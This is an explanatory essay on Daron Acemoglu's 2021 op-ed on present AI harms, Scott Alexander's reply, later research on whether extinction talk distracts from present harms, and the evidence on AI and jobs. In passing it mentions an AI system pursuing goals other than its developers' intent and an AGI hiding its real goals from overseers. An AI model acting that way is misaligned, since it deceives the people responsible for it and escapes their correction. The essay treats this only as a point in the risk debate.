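# Scott Alexander's "Contra Acemoglu": present AI harms and future AI risk

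## What Acemoglu wrote and how Alexander replied

In *The AI we should fear is already here*, a Washington Post opinion article, Daron Acemoglu (2021) argued that artificial intelligence was already taking people's jobs, helping governments and companies to watch them, skewing court decisions and damaging democratic debate. He concluded that people should attend to those harms and stop worrying about superintelligence. Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that present harms are not evidence that AI will be safe in the future. His post, *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, mixes argument with ridicule.

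Acemoglu is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on political economy, labor markets and technology. In 2021 general readers knew him mostly for *Why Nations Fail* (2012), which he wrote with James Robinson. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, which he received three years after the op-ed. Scott Alexander is the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. He has blogged about science, medicine, philosophy and politics since 2013, first at Slate Star Codex and since January 2021 at Astral Codex Ten.

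The op-ed was online by July 22, 2021. Alexander had replied by July 29, when the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021), an audio edition of the blog, carried his response. OpenAI released ChatGPT more than a year later, so neither man was writing about the chatbots most people now have in mind when they talk about AI. Acemoglu's examples were programs that rank social media posts, advise judges on bail and monitor warehouse workers.

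Programs like these are narrow AI, systems built for particular tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at human level or above in most mental work, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Acemoglu defines AGI as covering "human or superhuman levels in most activities", so the op-ed doesn't clearly separate it from superintelligence. People who worry about superintelligence usually worry about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. One possible cause is misalignment, where an AI system pursues something other than what the people responsible for it intended.

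### The op-ed

Acemoglu opened by arguing that alarm over AI focuses too much on the distant day when AGI arrives. He named four people who had warned of a superintelligence running amok: the technology entrepreneurs Bill Gates and Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. He did not describe any of their arguments. He wrote that we should be afraid, "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now."

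He justified the turn by saying that almost all progress to date had come on narrow tasks and that AI's capabilities involved nothing close to "true reasoning". These claims and a later remark that current technologies were "far from general intelligence" are the only parts of the article that bear on whether superintelligence is likely. Acemoglu no longer talks about AI this way. In August 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that you need "your head in the sand" to think AI is now a "stochastic parrot", a dismissive name for a language model that strings words together by statistical pattern without understanding them.

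Acemoglu then listed four harms of narrow AI. It was displacing workers. He cited his own research with three co-authors, which he summarized as finding that firms that raise their AI adoption by 1 percent cut their hiring by about 1 percent. Companies and governments were using it for surveillance, most brutally against the Uyghurs in China. American courts were using it in bail decisions and increasingly in sentencing. It was also "warping public discourse" on social media.

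Acemoglu gave jobs by far the most space. He wrote that the labor-market effects "may be the most ominous" and put them in historical context. From the end of the Second World War to the mid-1970s, American wages grew quickly for workers with and without much education. From the 1980s, median wages stagnated, and the real earnings of men without a college degree fell sharply. He attributed that decline to automation and to companies moving jobs abroad. He said explicitly that it began long before AI, but claimed that AI was now speeding it up.

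He then responded to economists who think such fears are overblown. They argue that automation makes firms more productive, and that the gains create demand for workers elsewhere in the economy, sometimes in the same firms that automated. Acemoglu accepted this reasoning but denied that it applied. When a machine takes over a task, the person who did it loses that work however well the machine performs. New demand for labor appears only if the machine lowers costs or raises output by a meaningful amount. He judged that AI in 2021 was good enough to replace people in some tasks but too mediocre to raise productivity much, and he called the result a "double whammy" for labor. His pessimism about jobs therefore depended on AI being unimpressive, and he conceded that the economists would have a point if the technology were "truly spectacular" at the tasks it performed.

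Acemoglu gave the other harms a few sentences each. AI lets employers monitor staff more closely in warehouses, fast-food restaurants and delivery work, which he expected to shift power further from workers to companies. He wrote that the evidence suggested algorithms used in criminal justice were reproducing existing biases and sometimes making them worse. His two complaints about AI's effect on democracy were that algorithms spread misinformation and that companies and governments were increasingly able to monitor and manipulate millions of people. He considered the second incompatible with true democracy.

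Acemoglu did not oppose AI as such. He wrote that people can develop it to displace and monitor workers or to extend what workers can do, and that the choice needs oversight from society and government. He named no law or agency that should provide it. In *Harms of AI*, a longer paper from the same year, Acemoglu (2021) likewise attributed the harms to how people were using and developing AI, not to its nature. The op-ed's last sentence returns to superintelligence, which Acemoglu had hardly mentioned since his opening paragraphs. He wrote that the best way to change course is to recognize the harms AI causes now and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence."

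### The reply

Alexander began with a backhanded compliment, writing that he respected Acemoglu's economics so much that he wished Acemoglu would stop embarrassing himself with articles like this one. He assigned the op-ed to a genre in which an eminent person from an unrelated field discovers AI risk and calls it stupid, and he named the psychologist Steven Pinker and the science fiction writer Ted Chiang as earlier contributors. He had written such a reply before, which helps explain the weary "again" in his title. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) answered a Chiang article that had presented runaway capitalism as the real danger to civilization.

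Alexander set out what he called the "main flaw" in Acemoglu's argument as a four-line parody: some people say AI might be dangerous in the future; AI is dangerous now; so it can't possibly be dangerous in the future; QED. Acemoglu never wrote the third line. He advised people to stop worrying, and the parody turns that advice into a prediction for comic effect. But there is a serious objection behind it. Anyone who tells people to stop worrying about a danger should give them a reason, such as that the danger is small or that the worrying itself does damage, and a list of other dangers is not such a reason. Alexander made the point with two comparisons. Nobody says that we can forget about famine in 2100 because climate change is feeding hurricanes and wildfires today, and no economist would argue that there is no need to fear a future collapse because the Dow fell half a percent yesterday.

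Alexander then said that the op-ed contained no argument beyond "AI does bad things now". That is a little too strong, since the op-ed's lines about narrow tasks and true reasoning at least begin one. A reader named Eugene Norman completed it, objecting that the climate comparison fails because later climate change is the same process further along, whereas nothing guarantees that narrow AI leads to superintelligence.

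In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Alexander questioned the line between narrow and general AI. He agreed that a formula that scores prisoners for parole will never do anything else. But many modern systems begin as learning programs, which become good at a task through training, and the same program can often learn other tasks. AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, mastered Go by playing against itself, then did the same with chess and with shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It could not have learned to design rockets, so it was not general, but it was much less narrow than the parole formula. Alexander expected learning programs to handle a wider range of tasks step by step, moving from games to writing and art, then to whole careers, and eventually to acting in the world in pursuit of larger goals. He thought progress was most likely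 to need a real breakthrough in motivation and attention.

Asked for a convincing case that AGI was possible within a period like fifty years, Alexander gave roughly even odds and admitted that his reasons would not satisfy a jury. On the danger itself, he cited Metaculus, a forecasting website, where forecasters then gave a 25 percent chance of a global catastrophe this century and a 23 percent chance that such a catastrophe would be related to AI. Together, those figures imply a chance of a little under 6 percent that an AI-related catastrophe will happen this century. None of this was in his original reply, where he set out only to show that Acemoglu had given no grounds for dismissing the risk.

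Alexander went on to argue that the quarrel was unnecessary. He wrote that researchers worried about present AI and researchers worried about superintelligence had already tried to work together, above all at the Asilomar Conference, where leading people from both groups drew up a joint agenda. He thought they had practical reasons to cooperate, since methods for looking inside an AI system could show how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions and might one day show whether an AGI was hiding its real goals.

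After pleading for peace, Alexander wrote, under a subheading that admitted the hypocrisy, that he personally found much of the research on the harms of narrow AI unconvincing. He stressed that he did not represent the movement concerned with long-term AI risk, that the people who did were "extremely concerned" about present harms, and that these were his "personal bad opinions only". A reader can reject all of the doubts that follow and still accept his objection about the main flaw.

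Alexander's doubts were mostly about jobs. He had followed the op-ed's links and found none that supported its case. The closest was the hiring study, in which Acemoglu and his co-authors reported no detectable effect on the labor market as a whole. Alexander thought AI probably would cause unemployment "sometime soon", and he favored discussing policies such as a universal basic income in advance. But he objected that a writer who tells people to set aside speculative future harms because visible present ones matter more should show that the present ones are visible. He offered no argument in the post about biased algorithms or damage to democracy, and instead referred readers to his earlier review of *Human Compatible*, Russell's book on AI risk.

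Surveillance was the one harm Alexander accepted without reservation, calling it real and "extremely bad". He then asked how much of the blame belonged to AI in particular, since electricity also powers the cameras and the fences, put lamplighters out of work and carried propaganda by radio and television. He was unsure what followed from this. He found Acemoglu's call for oversight so reasonable that it was a platitude, but he had two misgivings. The Catholic Church of the sixteenth century would gladly have overseen the printing press, and the Chinese surveillance state already has plenty of government oversight.

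Alexander argued that superintelligence does not fit this pattern. Older technologies made wrongdoing more efficient, but a superintelligent AI would be "an entirely new class of actor, whose ethics we have only partial control over". He concluded that not everyone has to be concerned, but that the difference is large enough that some people may fairly treat superintelligence as a separate worry.

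Alexander ended by guessing at Acemoglu's motive. He reasoned that Acemoglu was too clever to have left out the argument by accident, and so probably did not care about superintelligence at all. Alexander thought Acemoglu wanted to write about narrow AI and used "instead of worrying about superintelligence, worry about this" as a framing device to bring in a few more readers. Alexander had no evidence for this beyond the article's structure. His guess does fit the summary from MIT News, published by Acemoglu's own university, which covers oversight, the labor market, criminal justice and democratic discourse but leaves out superintelligence.

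The guess led Alexander to his sharpest jab. He wrote that Acemoglu had complained about algorithms that spread misinformation to maximize clicks, and that no regulation of AI would help unless humans resisted the same urge. When a reader took that sentence literally and proposed changing the incentives instead, Alexander admitted that he had meant it only as a rhetorical device, even though the point of the paragraph was to condemn false statements made for rhetorical effect. His more substantial complaint was that writers in this genre list the distinguished people who fear AI but never ask why they are afraid.

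Some of his readers thought the framing deserved a better defense than Acemoglu had given it. The public has only so much interest in AI, they suggested, and whatever goes to superintelligence is lost to unemployment or autonomous weapons. Alexander allowed that this could make sense, and he took it up the next day in Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*

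## Does worry about future AI take attention from present harms?

Alexander's parody presented the op-ed as an invalid argument that AI will be safe in the future because it is dangerous now. The readers who defended Acemoglu took the op-ed as advice about how to divide limited attention. Its opening supports their reading, because Acemoglu complains there about proportion, saying that alarm about AI "tends to focus too much" on the distant future. He closes with more extreme advice, to stop worrying about superintelligence altogether.

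Alexander's comparison with climate change shows that the inference is invalid, but it is a much weaker objection to the advice to deal with present harms first. A government that built storm shelters before it planned for famine in 2100 might be misallocating its budget without making a logical error. The comparison also makes the choice look easier than it may be with AI, because cutting greenhouse gas emissions helps with both the storms and the later famine. Alexander thought some AI research would serve both concerns too, but that claim needs evidence about AI, which the climate comparison can't provide.

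Whether the advice is good depends on how large the danger is and on whether worrying about it really costs other causes anything.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) proposed that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers at the agency put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. For a technology that might threaten the whole species, Price suggested the risk in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit.

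The forecasts that Alexander cited in 2021 implied a chance of just under 6 percent that AI would be involved in a global catastrophe this century, which is more than half a million times Price's limit. The comparison is loose, because a catastrophe need not mean extinction and nobody knows what in AI corresponds to a single flight. But even if the forecasts were a thousand times too high, the risk would far exceed the limit. Price also considered the objection that his rule would forbid almost anything, since a critic can always imagine a tiny chance of an enormous loss. He replied that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

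Price was answering an editorial in the journal *Nature*, but his rule applies equally to "stop worrying". The rule can't settle how to divide a budget between work on extinction and work on biased algorithms. Price accepted that limited time and money force choices, and he recommended that one community work on both. A skeptic could agree with all of this and still think there is little useful to do yet about extinction. The AI researcher Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that the unknowns grow exponentially as forecasts reach further ahead, which makes planning around them impractical. This argument supports Acemoglu's priorities better than anything in his op-ed, though it weakens as the technology gets closer.

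### Alexander's test cases

Richards and his co-authors also argued that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. Alexander had addressed a simpler version of this idea in his follow-up post on Astral Codex Ten, asking why nobody argues this way about anything else.

Alexander invented examples of telling people to worry about one problem instead of another. Nobody writes that we should worry about police faking evidence instead of police brutality, because those problems are so alike that anger about one feeds anger about the other. Nobody tells people to worry about new Covid variants in poor countries instead of Republican obstruction in Congress, because those have too little to do with each other. The examples closest to AI paired a large, speculative danger with a smaller, visible one. Alexander tried nuclear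 war with the civil war then going on in Ethiopia, and pandemic preparedness with people dying of pneumonia. He thought telling people to drop the larger worry sounded just as odd in these cases.

Alexander then compared worries to goods in economics. Two goods are complements if more of one makes people want more of the other, and substitutes if it makes them want less. He thought worries about different kinds of police misconduct were probably complements, and that most pairs of worries hardly affect each other. In his view, Acemoglu's advice makes sense only if worries about present and future AI are substitutes, and he joked that they would have to be the only such pair "in the entire intellectual universe". He found some partial exceptions, such as political parties telling opponents of abortion that they should care about newborn health instead, which he dismissed as bad faith. He also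 remembered an article in favor of moving money from research on curing disabilities to support for disabled people.

These cases show what sounds strange to say, which is poor evidence of where attention goes. Campaigners might compete hard for public interest but avoid attacking each other out of politeness. Alexander himself suspected that good causes had a "gentleman's agreement" not to attack each other, and thought it broke down over AI because many writers considered the long-term risk too silly to count as a cause.

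The cases also leave out the critics' main complaint, that the companies responsible for present harms are the ones advertising the future danger. A closer parallel would be a police department that answered complaints of brutality by holding press conferences about what robot officers might do in 2050. If a department did that, complaints about distraction would sound reasonable.

Alexander also rejected the version of the argument about money, though he thought it might work better than the one about attention. Funding for long-term AI research came from people who cared about existential risk, such as Elon Musk and the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund. He expected the fund to turn to nuclear war or pandemics if it gave up on AI, and he saw no reason why it or Musk would switch to algorithmic bias.

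The grant records from 2023, when warnings about extinction became front-page news, are consistent with work on present harms and work on future risk drawing on separate pools of money. The Ford Foundation is a major funder of work on present harms. In 2021 it gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for efforts focused on present harms. So concern about extinction did not immediately cut off funding for work on present harms. But Alexander's claim was about what donors concerned with long-term risk would otherwise have done with their money, and the grants don't show that. His claim also covers only private donors. A government that funds both kinds of work can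 move money between them.

### The critics' case

The argument became much more common in 2023. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and leading AI executives signed it. *Nature*'s editors responded in June with *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. In passages that Price quotes, they called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

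Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their list of present harms is more concrete than Acemoglu's and includes wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They accused corporate laboratories of producing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They called the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023 toothless, and complained that the commitments hinted at an apocalypse instead of addressing real risks.

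Hanna and Bender also wrote that language models have no understanding and cannot reason, but their accusation against the companies doesn't depend on that, because a company can find it convenient to talk about a danger that is real. Bender made the argument again in May 2026, when she told the BBC that companies were drawing attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of labor, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

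Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt these complaints as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation.
- It leads AI companies to frame public debate around future risks.
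- It leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with present harms. The premises imply that it does distract, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject a premise.

Swoboda and colleagues argued against both premises. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was the simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, and in tobacco and energy they did so while playing down risks. Swoboda and colleagues saw limited evidence that AI companies consistently steer debate toward the future. Among politicians, they cited California governor Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from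 the largest models. They rejected the second premise because attention is not always zero-sum, and concern about extinction may lead people to look at other AI risks too.

They judged the claims of distraction "largely unsupported" but conceded that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to remove prejudiced material from their training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that work ineffective. They also accepted that companies could distract people by talking only about abstract future systems and playing down current harms.

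One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. His affiliation is relevant, but readers can check the reasoning themselves. The weakest part is the argument that AI companies don't steer debate toward future risks. The evidence cited is allegations that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators, but a company could easily do that and steer public debate too. One governor's decisions in one year are also a small sample. The paper shows that critics had not proved their case, but it doesn't show that they were wrong.

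### What happens when people read about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the argument on individual readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's existential threats, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

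Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how large the impact would be if they happened. The table shows the effect of reading about existential risk. The P values are corrected for testing many hypotheses at once, because with many tests some results are likely to look significant by chance. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05.

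| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (P < 0.01) | not reported | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P < 0.01) | not reported | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

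The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. They did not make people think immediate harms were less likely, and in Study 1 they increased the belief that AI could cause such harms. Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. Job losses or biased decisions may have seemed smaller to people who had just read about the end of humanity. After the correction, the result misses significance by only a thousandth, which is too little to justify dismissing it. Study 3's failure to reproduce it is a better reason for doubt. That study's estimate has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so it is compatible with a small fall but not with one of 0.42. However, the studies were not identical. Participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement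 of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all of them, and half of the Study 2 participants were British. Hoes and Gilardi wrote in the body of the paper that they had found no *consistent* evidence of distraction, which is more accurate than their title.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, responded to the paper by admitting that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinion, which the experiments measured, from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy, and he thought the fear had proved unfounded in both cases. He thought groups concerned with present harms and groups concerned with catastrophe had often helped each other since Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

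The experiments can't confirm that second judgment. A participant who rates two dangers on separate scales can worry more about both, but a legislature can hold only so many hearings, an editor has one front page, and a funder has to refuse most applicants. The effects of a single set of headlines are also weak evidence about the effects of years of repeated coverage. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise treat the effects on public agendas, funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

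### Newsrooms and legislatures

Articles about extinction risk from AI were too few to have displaced much news coverage of present harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to identify the harms described in news stories published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. That period includes the extinction statement and the arguments that followed. In North America, 50.9 percent of the articles covered societal risks and 6.7 percent covered existential ones. Even if every article on existential risk had replaced one about a present harm, the loss would have been about one article in fifteen. The count gives a front-page story and a short item equal weight, and it leaves out many articles behind paywalls.

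An average can also hide differences between audiences. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, compared American outlets by political leaning. When right-wing outlets wrote about failures of AI systems, they concentrated on extinction and loss of control, whereas left-wing outlets wrote about unreliable chatbots. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 25.7 percent of articles in right-wing outlets and 36.7 percent in left-wing ones. Worry about future AI drawing attention from present harms could produce a pattern like this, but so could ordinary political differences in what editors consider important.

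The critics' best example comes from international summits. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, leaving one for harms to democracy, rights and fairness. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the Paris summit of 2025. It supports the change because resources are limited, but argues that policymakers should still understand the long-term threat. This is a more moderate version of Acemoglu's advice and is easier to defend.

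In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), who works for AlgorithmWatch, an organization that reports on automated decision-making, claimed that talk of existential risk had already damaged legislation. He noted that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. A few months later, he wrote, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. This sequence doesn't show that the warning led her to oppose parts of the Act. Companies that feared the Act's costs had reason to lobby against it whether or not anyone mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also pointed out that frightening politicians is a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened politicians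 may regulate more.

Elsewhere, lawmakers have discussed the harms on Acemoglu's list at length. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) analyzes what members of 33 parliaments have said about AI and work. Lost jobs and insecure incomes make up 53.1 percent of what they say about threats, and control over workers another 19.5 percent. The study covers only debates about work, so it can't compare these worries with existential risk. It does show that present concerns compete with one another for attention. When members discuss regulation, they talk most about protecting copyright, the media and creative work, and less about the software that manages employees.

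*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined all 18 reports that US state AI committees had published. Discrimination or toxic content came up in 61 percent of them, and worsening inequality or job quality in 44 percent. None discussed AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, although 48 percent of the research papers used for comparison did. The committees advise legislatures and don't write laws, but their reports show what state policymakers were thinking about. The reports still covered risks in much less depth than benefits. In eleven of them, the committees wanted to use AI for economic growth, and in ten, to improve government services. If anything took the committees' attention from present harms, it was more likely these hopes than worry about AI with conflicting goals.

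## How strong was the evidence of present harm?

Even if worry about future AI did draw attention away from present harms, redirecting it would be worthwhile only if those harms were real and large. Alexander objected that if Acemoglu wanted to put visible damage ahead of speculative damage, he had to show that the damage was visible. For jobs, the op-ed relied on one figure, a cut in hiring of about 1 percent at firms that raise their AI adoption by 1 percent.

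### The hiring study

The number comes from research by Acemoglu and the economists David Autor, Jonathon Hazell and Pascual Restrepo. Alexander quoted their working paper, *AI and Jobs* (2020). A journal published the final version, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022), nine months after the op-ed.

The researchers had no list of companies that used AI, so they inferred AI use from job advertisements, reasoning that a company adopting AI would advertise for skills such as machine learning or image recognition. Burning Glass Technologies, which collects advertisements from about 40,000 websites, gave them nearly every online vacancy in the United States from 2010 to 2018. They left out information technology and professional services, where many firms sell AI to others. They treated each firm's vacancies in one local labor market as a single workplace.

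The researchers estimated each workplace's exposure to AI, meaning the share of its work that AI could do, from the jobs it advertised in 2010–2012, before the boom in AI hiring. Comparing workplaces that adopted AI with those that didn't could have misled them, because a growing company may buy new technology and hire more people at the same time. They used three existing measures of which jobs AI could do. Felten, Raj and Seamans matched areas of AI progress, such as image recognition, with the abilities each job requires. Webb looked for overlaps between AI patents and job descriptions. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock scored tasks on their suitability for machine learning, including some that AI could not do yet.

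The table shows how vacancies changed between 2010–2012 and 2016–2018 for each additional standard deviation of exposure, roughly the gap between finance and mining. The last column compares workplaces within the same firm, so differences between firms can't explain the result.

| Measure of exposure | AI vacancies | Other vacancies | Other vacancies, same firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | +16% | −14% | −5% |
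| Webb | +7% | −17% | −2% |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | +4% | +7% | +1% |

With the Felten measure, exposed workplaces consistently advertised fewer ordinary jobs. The results with the Webb measure are mostly similar, though the effect shrinks and sometimes changes sign when the researchers add controls. The third measure shows no consistent fall. Acemoglu and colleagues gave it less weight because it was also poor at predicting which workplaces would hire AI specialists, which is a fair reason. But in the 2020 version they still called the hiring evidence "suggestive but inconclusive", and the op-ed left that caution out.

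The op-ed's figure probably comes from the Felten measure, where a 16 percent rise in AI vacancies goes with a 14 percent fall in other vacancies. In the journal version, the researchers made a stricter calculation from the same-firm comparison and estimated that 10 percent more AI adoption went with 3 percent less hiring of other workers, less than a third of the op-ed's ratio. They also reported that workplaces that expanded their use of AI tended to hire more people. The fall in hiring appears only in the small part of AI adoption that a workplace's original mix of jobs predicts. Taken literally, the op-ed's sentence is therefore wrong about firms in general.

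The timing supports Acemoglu better. AI exposure, by the Felten measure, had no clear relationship with ordinary hiring from 2010 to 2014. From 2014 to 2018, when AI vacancies surged, each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with about 12 percent fewer ordinary vacancies. If some older difference between these workplaces had caused the fall, a similar fall would probably have appeared before 2014 too. Controlling for exposure to conventional software hardly changed the main result.

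The researchers then looked for the same effect in whole industries and occupations, and found no relationship between exposure to AI and employment. Their industry data stopped in 2016, which left out much of the surge, but their occupation data ran to 2018. They concluded that wages were unaffected as well, but their estimate using the Felten measure suggests that wages in more exposed occupations grew about 0.17 percentage points a year more slowly after 2010, a difference nearly three times the standard error. The other two measures show no similar slowdown.

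Hiring can fall at firms that adopt AI while the total stays level. Suppose ten insurers each hire 100 people a year, or 1,000 altogether. Two of them start using AI to process claims and cut their hiring to 80 each. The other eight find it easier to recruit and hire 105 each, so the total is still 1,000. A researcher who compared the two groups would find the adopters hiring 24 percent fewer people per firm than the rest.

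A fall in total hiring can also be too small to notice. If the two adopters were among a thousand insurers and the others changed nothing, the 40 missing hires would be 0.04 percent of the total. Acemoglu and colleagues preferred this kind of explanation because AI had spread to only a limited part of the economy. But even on their reading, the study was evidence only of an early effect in some workplaces, whereas Acemoglu had used it in an article about costs that AI was imposing on society "right now".

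### When automation costs jobs

The study also contains a formula for the argument behind Acemoglu's "double whammy", that AI too mediocre to raise productivity much is bad for workers. It assumes that AI can fully replace people in certain tasks and that AI starts as a small part of a workplace's costs:

change in employment = exposure × [−1 + (ε × ρ − 1) × π]

The −1 is the displacement effect, the work that people lose when AI takes over their tasks. The rest is the productivity effect. Cheaper production lets the workplace sell more, so it needs more people for the tasks AI can't do. Here π is the percentage by which AI cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over, ρ measures how far the workplace passes its savings on in lower prices, and ε measures how strongly customers respond to lower prices.

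Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI takes over 10 percent of a workplace's tasks, that ρ is 1 and that ε is 3. If AI does the tasks 10 percent more cheaply, employment falls by 8 percent. If it does them 50 percent more cheaply, the saving creates just enough new work to make up for the tasks people lose, and employment stays the same. Employment rises only if the saving is larger than that, and a saving of 60 percent raises it by 2 percent.

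The fall in hiring at exposed workplaces therefore gave Acemoglu and his colleagues a reason to think that the productivity gains from AI were still small. But the formula describes a single workplace and holds the rest of the economy fixed. The economists Acemoglu was answering expected much of the new demand for labor to appear elsewhere, so a fall at exposed workplaces can't refute them.

### Two other papers from the time

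Alexander supported his doubts with a second study, Scholl and Hanson's *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2019). It used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, change in pay or employment. The kinds of jobs that experts rated as highly automated also stayed the same, though they might have changed if a new technology had taken over. Throughout the period, jobs in which equipment sets the pace were the most likely to be automated.

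Alexander inaccurately wrote that Scholl and Hanson had tried "the same analysis" as Acemoglu's team. Scholl and Hanson studied automation of every kind, most of it unrelated to AI, and they studied occupations rather than workplaces. Their result agrees with the hiring study's finding of no effect on occupations, but it doesn't test the fall in hiring at exposed workplaces. In the blog post *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson (2020) allowed that there might be effects in narrow categories, such as jobs that use robots. He added in May 2025 that, according to Scholl, five more years of data had not changed the results much.

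Scholl and Hanson also concluded that workers have little to fear if an automation revolution does come. Their data can't support that, because they found no revolution in the period they studied and so couldn't observe how one affects workers.

Acemoglu was more cautious about the evidence in his academic work than in his op-ed, where he told newspaper readers to recognize AI's "tangible costs". A month later, in *Harms of AI*, dated August 2021, he discussed many of the same dangers, including excessive automation, lower wages and damage to political debate, but wrote that there was "no conclusive evidence suggesting that these costs are imminent or substantial". In slides for an October talk on the paper, he said there was not yet enough data to settle the competing claims about AI.

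Acemoglu gave a good reason for studying the harms despite the weak evidence. They might be hard or even impossible to reverse once they had fully arrived. But people who worry about superintelligence give much the same reason for working on it early. If the possibility of irreversible harm justifies concern about jobs despite weak evidence, then weak evidence alone can't justify dismissing concern about extinction. Acemoglu would have needed to argue that his own worries were much more probable, or that work on them was more useful.

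### Payroll records to June 2026

Economists now have better data, and an effect on one group of workers has become easier to see. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records from ADP. Their August 2026 version follows between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

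They found no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If the exposed occupations had grown as fast as the others, they would have employed 110 young workers for every 100 they had before. They employed 89, a shortfall of 19 percent, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9 percent, so the shortfall does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. Older workers had no comparable gap.

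Companies hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI but did not let more of them go. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly used it to assist their own work. Acemoglu had drawn the same distinction in the op-ed.

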